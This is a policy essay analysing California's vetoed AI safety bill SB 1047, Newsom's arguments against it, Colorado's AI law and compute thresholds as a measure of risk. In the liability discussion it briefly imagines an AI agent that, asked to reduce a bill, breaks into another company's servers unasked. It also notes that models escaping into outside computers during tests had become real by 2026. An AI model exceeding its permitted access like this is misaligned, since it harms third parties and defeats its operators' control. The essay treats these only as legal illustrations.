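The duties before release depended much more on capability. The developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

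SB 1047 would also have barred developers from using a dangerous model themselves, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that kept such a model private but used it to write software would have broken the same rule as one that sold it to the public.

Under early versions of the ban, developers had to "refrain" from training or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection consulted a dictionary definition of "refrain" and concluded that the bill arguably required a developer only to try its best. Its amendments removed the restriction on starting training and prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final text changed this wording to "will cause or materially enable".

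The change from "can" to "will" matters because a model can be capable of causing great harm and still be unlikely to cause any. A developer that found its model could design a pathogen might still have lawfully released it by restricting access to a few vetted laboratories. A dangerous capability therefore called for safeguards, and only the risk that remained after them could block release.

### What "materially enabled" and "unreasonable risk" mean

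The bill defines neither phrase. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says judges will often look for a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without the developer's actions. Mowshowitz similarly reads "materially" as requiring a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome.

A strict but-for test works badly when there are several dangerous models. If two companies release models that can design the same weapon, each can say that the attacker would otherwise have used the other's, so neither model is a but-for cause. California tort law has a "substantial factor" test that can deal with some such cases. The exclusion for public information also suggests that the Legislature did not want one covered model to excuse another, since it counts only sources other than covered models.

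The test is also unclear about help that only saves time. If a model cuts two years of work to two months, a determined group might have succeeded without it, but many groups would have given up.

"Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, where courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of avoiding it. Under a well-known American formula, a precaution is required when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the loss. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It would save an expected $4.5 million a year, so under this formula a developer should adopt it if it costs less than that. But nobody has reliable probabilities for a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

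If a chatbot repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook and a reader uses it to make a weapon, the exclusion for public information applies, provided that an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained the book. It is much less clear that the exclusion applies if the chatbot spends weeks helping the reader work out why his attempts keep failing, because its diagnosis of his particular mistake is not in print, even though every general principle it relies on may be.

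A model that gives precise instructions for attacking a water system is a clearer case, because the cyberattack clause expressly mentions such instructions. Vague encouragement would not be enough. If the instructions exploit a flaw that anyone can read about online, the developer can again rely on the exclusion. If the model found the flaw itself, it has probably materially enabled the attack, and the developer's position depends on its safeguards. Refusals that hold up under testing might make the risk reasonable for a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. They would help far less if the developer published the weights, since the safety protocol had to address what would happen if somebody removed the safeguards.

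The last case is an agent that attacks without being told to. A customer tells it to reduce his computing bill, and it breaks into another company's servers to get free capacity. The model causes the harm directly, so there is no need to decide whether it enabled anyone. If the servers ran a regional power grid, the cyberattack clause would apply regardless of the agent's state of mind. If they belonged to a retailer, the case would depend on whether a hypothetical person who took the same steps would have known that he had no permission.

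An intrusion that cost the retailer $5 million would not have been a critical harm. It would still have mattered to the developer's next assessment, because an agent that breaks into one network unasked may be capable of a much more damaging attack. It could also have been a reportable incident.

### Misuse that a developer cannot foresee

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, and that a developer could not foresee or block every conceivable use of a model. This is a serious objection to holding the maker of a general tool responsible for everything people do with it. The same model may help one customer secure a network and another break into it, and the developer may have no way to tell them apart.

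But SB 1047 did not make developers responsible for everything. It required reasonable care, the care that a sensible person would take in the same position, and a developer could meet that standard even if a disaster followed. California law already imposes a similar duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The bill added four factors for a court to consider:

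- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could not win a case merely by showing that its rivals were just as careless, and a developer with a weak protocol could still argue that it had acted reasonably. If no competent test would have revealed the potential for a misuse, that would count heavily in the developer's favour.

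Wiener had made concessions to the industry on this point. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk, which sounded closer to a guarantee, although the June text said the phrase did not mean certainty. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that on 15 August 2024 he changed the standard and removed the penalty for perjury.

Mowshowitz answered the complaint made on behalf of open models by arguing that a developer was not liable if an attacker could have done the same damage by other means. If the attacker could not have, and the developer had no reasonable way to prevent the damage, he argued that releasing the model was negligent and the company should not do it. This argument is persuasive at the extremes, but less so when a model makes an attack somewhat easier and also does a great deal of good. That may be the most common case, and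 the one in which reasonable people would disagree most.

The Chamber's alternative also has gaps. A user who intends mass murder may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and no user intended harm in the case of the agent that attacks unasked. The bill left existing law in place, so making the developer liable would not have excused a guilty user. But the bill would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under it to customers.

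The remaining objection is mostly about hindsight. A jury that has just heard about hundreds of deaths may find it hard to believe that nobody could have foreseen them. Few methods for testing frontier models were established in 2024, so a developer would also have had little idea how much testing a court would consider enough. The four factors and the annual advice that the bill required from the state would have given it some guidance, but its best defence would probably have been a good record of its tests.

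### Penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. From 1 January 2026, the penalties would have applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The harm would not have had to reach $500 million, so if a developer ignored its own protocol and one person was hurt as a result, the state could in principle have sought a penalty.

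Early drafts allowed the percentage penalties without any such harm or threat. Mowshowitz called the change "a big compromise", because a company that neglected its duties would now face a large fine only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Before then, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction ordering the company to correct the violation or stop the release.

The maximum penalties were small compared with the harms in question. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, 30% is about $42 million, less than a tenth of the smallest financial loss that counted as critical harm. The maximum also depended on what the model cost to train, so it would have been lower for a cheaper model even if that model did more damage. Damages could have been much larger. The Attorney General could seek compensation and, in bad enough cases, punitive damages, while victims kept their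 right to sue under ordinary law.

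## Newsom's veto and the argument from deployment context

In September 2024, Newsom said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that California had to lead on AI regulation because Washington had not acted, but that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, KQED reported. When he vetoed the bill later that month, on 29 September, much of his objection was that it applied to models based on their size, regardless of where and how people used them.

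Newsom had spent the month signing laws that mostly regulated particular uses of AI. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) reports that he signed 17 AI bills in 30 days. One set rules for health plans that use AI to review treatment. Another, SB 926, has an intent-based trigger. It made it a crime to intentionally create and distribute realistic sexual images of a real person that cause serious distress. But AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, so Newsom did not object to regulating developers as such.

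### Four arguments for the veto

Newsom gave four reasons, in a few sentences each, and left some of the steps unstated. With those steps supplied, his argument about small models runs:

1. A law against AI catastrophes should cover the models that could cause one.
2. A small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large general one, or more so.
3. SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models.
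4. The public would take the law as a sign that the state had the danger under control.
5. So the law would miss some dangerous models and make people less watchful about them.

The federal government had already acted on something like the second premise when President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 did not copy that threshold, so a model built to design viruses could have fallen outside the bill.

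The fourth premise is weaker. Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" but offered no evidence that people would feel one. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the bill was incomplete. The veto blocked the bill's duties on large models and did nothing about small ones. If Newsom was worried about specialised models, he could have signed SB 1047 and asked for a second bill.

His argument about basic functions points the other way:

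1. A safety rule should burden an activity in proportion to its danger.
2. People use large models for many harmless jobs, such as summarising emails.
3. SB 1047 applied the same strict standards to a large model whatever job it did.
4. So it burdened harmless activity without making anyone safer.

The argument from deployment context is strongest for a large model that can do only harmless things, such as a weather model. Under SB 1047, its developer would have had to pay for yearly audits even though nobody could use its forecasts to build a weapon.

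For a general model the argument is much weaker, because the bill put its duties on the model's developer, not on each use. A travel agency that used a covered model to plan holidays would have had no duty to test it. Using the model to book hotels also doesn't remove its capabilities in chemistry. The developer might have passed some of its costs on to the agency through higher prices, but Anthropic (2024), which expected the bill to cover it, told Newsom that the burden on companies like itself was likely to be feasible.

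The argument about deployment context is the one that news reports quoted most:

1. The harm that an AI system can do depends on where people use it and for what.
2. The risk is greatest in high-risk environments, in critical decisions and where the system uses sensitive data.
3. SB 1047 took none of these into account.
4. So its strict rules applied in the wrong places.

The law treats many general-purpose technologies this way. An electric motor has to meet stricter rules in a hospital lift than in a toy train, and the company that installs the lift knows the setting better than the motor's manufacturer does. The third premise is true of SB 1047's coverage trigger but overstated as a criticism of the whole bill. Under the bill, whether a developer could release a dangerous model depended partly on who would have access to it. The definition of critical harm also singled out attacks on critical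 infrastructure, a high-risk environment by most definitions.

Newsom's last argument concerned evidence:

1. Costly rules for a young technology should rest on evidence about where the technology is heading.
2. That evidence should show which capabilities are becoming dangerous, how soon, and in what kinds of model.
3. The drafters of SB 1047 did not have such an analysis.
4. So the state should get one before it legislates.

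The federal order that introduced the 10^26 figure gave no reason for choosing it, which supports the third premise. The state of safety testing also supports that premise. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

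Wiener replied to the veto in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". That is an appeal to authority, and there were better answers. An analysis of AI's trajectory could have come after the bill became law and informed the yearly updates to its compute thresholds. The bill would also have produced some of the missing evidence. Anthropic argued that requiring safety protocols, and judging a company's liability partly by their quality, would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. Neither answer helps a company that has to comply before the science exists, although the bill's standard of reasonable care would have taken the state of the science into account.

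### Wider and narrower coverage

Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true. If size is a poor guide to danger, a size threshold will miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones, as California's industry groups had already argued in April. But a legislator who can only move the threshold can't address both criticisms at once. Lowering it would cover more small models but also more harmless ones, while raising it would cover fewer of both.

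California would have needed a different kind of trigger to satisfy both arguments. The obvious candidate is a two-part test based on what a model can do and where people use it, but its effect would depend on how the law combined the two parts.

If a law requires both a dangerous capability and a risky setting, it covers a small virus-design model at a company that makes DNA to order and exempts a weather model, which fits both of Newsom's arguments. But it also exempts a very dangerous general model that its developer has not yet deployed, or has put into a cookery app. If either condition is enough, the law covers that general model, but it also covers every small program that sorts job applications, which a law on mass casualties does not need to cover.

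The law would work better if it covered models based on their capability and set developers' duties based on the deployment context. A capable model in a secure laboratory mainly needs protection against theft. The same model on a public website also needs safeguards against misuse, and publishing its weights requires even more caution because the developer can't take them back. SB 1047 already largely tied duties to context, since its requirements for release depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. But it had no capability test for coverage, because Wiener had deleted the one in his March draft.

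Critics of that test had a point, because someone would have to test a great many small models to find the dangerous ones. Newsom wanted to avoid "curtailing the very innovation" that he thought served the public, and requiring every small developer to test its models would curtail more innovation than SB 1047 would have. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) faced a similar difficulty in a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly. They feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator, so they wanted a way for small firms to meet the same requirements. But they also feared that the bill would make it harder for small firms to compete.

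A two-part test could probably satisfy both of Newsom's arguments in a narrow field such as biology. Regulators could test only the models trained on a short list of sensitive data, such as the genomes of dangerous viruses, and exempt the rest. Doing this for general models would have been much harder in 2024, when Lofgren objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that reliable tests did not exist.

### Four test cases

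Newsom did not define his three context criteria. On an ordinary reading of his words, they give quite different results from SB 1047:

| Model | SB 1047 | Newsom's context criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that screens job applicants | Not covered | Covered |
| Large model that writes recipes | Covered | Not covered |
| Large model used only inside its developer's laboratory | Covered | Probably not covered |
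| Large general model whose later uses are unknown at release | Covered | No clear answer |

The hiring model is the strongest example in favor of the criteria. An inexpensive program could unfairly reject thousands of people, using their personal data to make a decision that matters a great deal to them. A law on hiring should cover such a program whatever its size. But it is hard to see how it could cause mass casualties, so SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, was not flawed for leaving it out.

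It would be right to exempt a model that could only write recipes, but nobody has much reason to spend $100 million on training one. The realistic case is a cookery app built on a general model. The app is low-risk, and SB 1047 would not have applied to its maker unless the maker did an enormous amount of fine-tuning. The context criteria would rightly exempt the app, but they would also wrongly exempt the underlying model, which another customer can ask about nerve agents.

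A developer might use a large model only in its own laboratory, to write software and run experiments. The model would make no decisions about members of the public and might hold no sensitive data. If "high-risk environment" means somewhere like a hospital or a power station, Newsom's criteria would not cover it. Yet a thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could break into outside computers during a test. By 2026, that last danger was no longer hypothetical. SB 1047 required developers to have protections against theft in place before training began, and it restricted their own use of a dangerous model.

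Newsom's defenders could reply that a laboratory full of powerful AI agents is itself a high-risk environment. That is sensible, but the laboratory is risky because of what its models can do, so judging the environment's risk amounts to judging the models' capability.

The general model is the most common of the four cases and the hardest. On the day a company publishes its weights, nobody knows whether people will use it to teach algebra, diagnose illness or write malicious software. If the law treats unknown uses as risky, it covers every general model, even for basic functions, which was Newsom's complaint. If the law treats them as safe until someone does something risky, the developer's duties begin after the developer has lost control of the model. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open model that people were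 using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms prohibited this, but the developer could not withdraw the model.

Rules based on context are easier to apply to the organisation that deploys a model, since a hospital, for example, knows where it is using the model. A later law on hospitals could deal with a bad diagnosis, but not with a user who hides his purpose.

In a Fortune article against the bill, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected to holding developers liable for misuse because, she wrote, they can't predict every possible use of their models. This objection applies equally to a rule that depends on how a model will be used but takes effect before release. If developers can't foresee how people will use a model, the law must either judge it by something they do know, such as its size or test results, or place no duty on them at that stage.

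### Colorado and the harms that context rules address

Newsom's criteria resemble those in laws about automated decisions, which mostly aim to protect individuals from unfair treatment. Colorado passed such a law in May 2024, four months before the veto. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, as Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act* explains. Businesses had to assess the impact of these systems and tell people when AI played a part in "consequential decisions" about them. Newsom's phrases "critical decision-making" and "high-risk environments" are close to the Colorado law's terms, though he did not mention Colorado.

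Colorado based its law on how AI is used, but still faced a dispute over the burdens the law imposed. Governor Jared Polis signed it only after asking legislators to revisit it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The state postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

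Colorado's replacement law drops the category of high-risk systems and instead applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including employment, housing and health care (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, an employer using such a tool must notify job applicants beforehand. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the applicant can request human review of the decision.

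Elon Musk cautiously supported SB 1047, but his company xAI has challenged even the narrower law in court. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that a court order temporarily bars the state's Attorney General from enforcing it.

Colorado's new law excludes a general-purpose language model if nobody has configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. This is workable for banks and employers, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. An acceptable use policy would not stop somebody who wanted to poison a city's water. Bengio had already argued that developers of much more capable open models should have to do more than ban illegal activity in their terms of service.

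The replacement law applies to technology that processes personal data and helps someone make a decision about an individual. A model could help a terrorist design a pathogen without doing either. Newsom's criteria were looser, but two of them, critical decisions and sensitive data, have the same limitation. The model makes no critical decision about anyone, since the terrorist has already decided to attack. A court might stretch "sensitive data" to include the genome of a dangerous virus, but the phrase normally refers to facts about people.

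The high-risk environment criterion fits better. If a model controls the valves at a chemical plant, a malfunction could kill many people. A rule for chemical plants would apply however small the model was, while SB 1047 would have missed a small one. But the criterion fails for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can work from home and is unlikely to tell a regulator.

Newsom's administration did study mass-casualty risks by context, one sector at a time. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure. The office had begun with energy, and he told it to examine water the following year and communications soon after. These analyses could help a water company protect itself, but SB 896 does not require AI developers to make their models safer.

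Lofgren and Eshoo also proposed federal rules to control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such controls would work whichever model an attacker used, and even if he used none. They argued that a California restriction on open models would achieve little, because someone could release the same model in another state and Californians could download it. Physical controls are probably the strongest alternative to SB 1047 that its opponents offered for these weapons. They would not stop a cyberattack on a power grid, which requires little equipment beyond a computer.

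### The positions for and against the bill

The bill split the industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also took the unusual step of urging Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024).

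Much of the opposition concerned the bill's priorities. The eight members of Congress wrote on 15 August that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" and largely ignored demonstrable problems such as misinformation and deepfakes, according to ArcaMax's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Li made the same complaint about bias and deepfakes. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill. He agreed that SB 1047 did not deal with deepfakes but said the state needed laws against both kinds of harm. Newsom signed several deepfake bills that September, which supports Gandhi's argument because it showed that California could legislate on both in one session.

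Eight business and policy groups also called the larger harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it is weak evidence about models that did not exist yet.

The best-known researchers on the other side were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They wrote to Newsom with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but argued that the risks were probable enough to justify safety tests, particularly as companies were building agents that could act without human direction. Former insiders gave similar warnings about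 cyberattacks and biological weapons in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). Both letters offered expert judgements about the future rather than measurements, so they did not fully answer Newsom's demand for evidence.

People also disagreed about who should be responsible for misuse. NetChoice and its allies thought the bill's basic mistake was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the bill to telling people never to produce raw materials that someone might turn into something dangerous. This comparison is unfair, because the bill banned release only if an unreasonable risk remained. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out, it required no licence or advance permission, relied on companies to assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, which would have made companies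 liable even if they had taken proper care.

Some of Li's objections rested on misreadings of the bill. She wrote that it regulated models that used a certain amount of computing power or cost $100 million, but a model had to meet both conditions. She also feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source software, because programmers would not build on a model that its developer could delete. Bengio answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. Li's worry about liability was more serious, because the developer of an open model has few ways to prevent misuse after release and so might decide not to publish it.

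OpenAI objected more to the state's role than to the bill's requirements. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, while states could deal with issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He exaggerated only slightly, since the letter objects to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks but not to what developers would have had to do.

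Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day and took a more favourable view. It thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the audit rules might draw attention away from safety. It expected that criminals or others could seriously misuse AI within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

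Anthropic also shared Newsom's wish for adaptable regulation, but it wanted the flexibility to be in the duties rather than the coverage thresholds. It accepted the bill's thresholds because it thought they were clearly aimed at developers with substantial resources. It wanted each company to design its own safety protocol and face consequences if the protocol failed. More prescriptive rules could follow in two or three years, once the industry knew what worked. On this view, a crude threshold does little harm as long as the duties it triggers can change.

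### What Newsom accepted

Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also rejected most of OpenAI's main objection. He disagreed with people who saw no role for California in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence.

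Wiener welcomed these statements but said he would have preferred to hear the governor's criticisms while he could still amend the bill. Other supporters were harsher. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed pressure from Silicon Valley.

A legislator can consistently demand evidence and refuse to wait for a catastrophe, since test results and minor incidents can provide evidence before anyone dies. But such evidence mainly shows what models can do. It would help a legislator choose a better capability threshold, and would be much less useful for deciding which workplaces or decisions need special rules. Newsom's demand for an analysis of AI's trajectory therefore fits badly with his emphasis on deployment context.

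He asked three experts to help produce that analysis: Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li was a controversial choice because she had campaigned against SB 1047 and, as Fortune (2024) noted, her AI start-up had raised $230 million. The governor's office described their task as studying "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", and released the group's final report on frontier AI policy the following June (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

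## How closely training compute tracks dangerous capability

Newsom's argument about small models assumes that a model trained with relatively little computing power can be as dangerous as one of the largest. The experts he appointed after the veto partly agreed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number. Its list of eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025 shows why, because some of them differ widely in training compute. The list includes xAI's Grok-3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts Grok-3 above 10^26 operations and the other three between 3.5 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25.

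Most of the data on this question concern general ability. Epoch's Capabilities Index, for example, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A high score doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon, so it is only indirect evidence of danger. Government institutes have tested models' hacking ability directly.

### How many models have crossed the threshold

Published sources disagree about how many models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 16 October 2025) says that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, an undated article written after Newsom signed SB 53, says that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training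 runs.

Brookings is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. GPT-4 was already within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023.

The most recent figures are in a table that accompanies Epoch's May 2026 analysis of open models. It puts at least three models above the threshold:

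| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |

Epoch AI does not present the table as a complete count. Its older list, based on mid-2025 data, also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but marked the figure as speculative and gave a range that began at half the threshold. The newer table has no figure for that model. So "a few" was right for October 2025.

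The true number in 2026 is probably higher, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much, because the companies have not disclosed the training compute of their leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's table leaves the figure blank for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Yet in late September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still Grok 4, which was then more than a year old.

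Outsiders can calculate training compute if a company reveals the size of its model and dataset, or how many chips it used and for how long. When a company reveals neither, Epoch has sometimes estimated compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute would produce the scores of the model in question. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

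An error of that size can easily change whether a model appears to be covered. Epoch's older list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, while its newer table puts it at six times that figure, above the threshold. The method also assumes that performance tracks compute, so its estimates are poor evidence of that relationship. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

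For now, the developer of a closed model decides whether the law applies using a training compute figure that only it knows. If the developer publishes nothing under SB 53, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the developer is breaking the law. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify whether the law applies, and they mostly can't do so for the closed models of 2026.

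### Models that did more with less

OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new flagship in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, which had not happened with any earlier GPT.

The explanation lies in how companies divide training between two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training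 compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training.

Epoch's later table lists GPT-5's training compute as 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5. On that estimate, one of the most capable models in the world in August 2025 was below the 10^26 threshold. Epoch labels the figure speculative, and GPT-5 would be above the threshold if the true figure were just over 50% higher.

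The same table contains larger mismatches between models from different companies:

| Larger model | Compute | Index score | Smaller model | Compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | DeepSeek-V3, updated (March 2025) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

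In each pair, the smaller model used roughly a hundredth of the compute and scored about the same. The scores have margins of error of several points, and two models with the same score can have quite different strengths, but a hundredfold difference in compute is too large to attribute to noise. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly reports that Grok 4 was not judged much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods.

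Compute still matters a great deal when methods are similar. Epoch estimates that the smallest Llama 3.1 model from Meta took 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train and the largest took 3.8 × 10^25, about 32 times as many. Their index scores are 116 and 129. Training compute is therefore a fair guide to which of two models from the same developer and period is more capable. It is a much poorer guide across developers, and it gets worse over time.

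### How fast the requirement falls

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer needs the original amount divided by g^t. Suppose a dangerous capability took 10^26 operations in 2024. If efficiency triples every year, a developer needs 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, in 2026. If it improves sixfold every year, the developer needs 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24.

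Estimates of g differ widely. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a low estimate of a doubling every 16 months, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Other estimates range from a factor of about 3 a year to somewhere between 16 and 60.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed in 2025 | Compute needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
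| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Epoch's table offers a rough check on the low end. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 126. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with 2.3 × 10^24, about a ninth as many. This implies that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of at least 3 a year.

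High estimates need more care, because the answer depends heavily on which models one compares. DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with a hundredth of its compute before Grok 3 came out. Kimi K2.5, released eleven months after Grok 3, scored nine points higher than Grok 3 with a sixtieth of its compute. Most of that apparent gain of more than 60 times in a year was therefore a difference between two companies in the same winter. The last row of the table also looks implausible as a forecast, because it implies that a developer could match a giant model of 2024 with about a thirtieth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 2 70B in 2023.

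Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about a ninth of that in 2026. A new model with that capability would then fall below the compute threshold, and training it would cost far too little to meet SB 1047's cost test. As Reason Foundation points out, a fixed threshold would still cover an older, less efficient model with the same abilities.

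### Computation after training

SB 53 counts operations from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note, so a company cannot stay below it merely by moving work from pre-training to post-training. The shift to reinforcement learning weakens the threshold only because each operation has achieved more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

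That effect may not last. Epoch cited an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months, and argued in September 2025 that they could not sustain this for much more than a year. After that, post-training would make up a large part of total training compute, and further progress would again require much bigger training runs. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026 but has not disclosed how much compute it used, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

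Computation at the time of use is a more lasting difficulty, because a count of training operations does not include it. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts at a task and keep the best one. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and an attacker can tell which attempts work by trying them. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^n. This is 2% for one attempt and about 87% for 100, although the model's weights and training compute are the same in both cases.

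*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how these methods can change a model's risk without more training. Running a model 100 times costs more than running it once, which limits who can do it. But that limit is weakening quickly. Epoch reports that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

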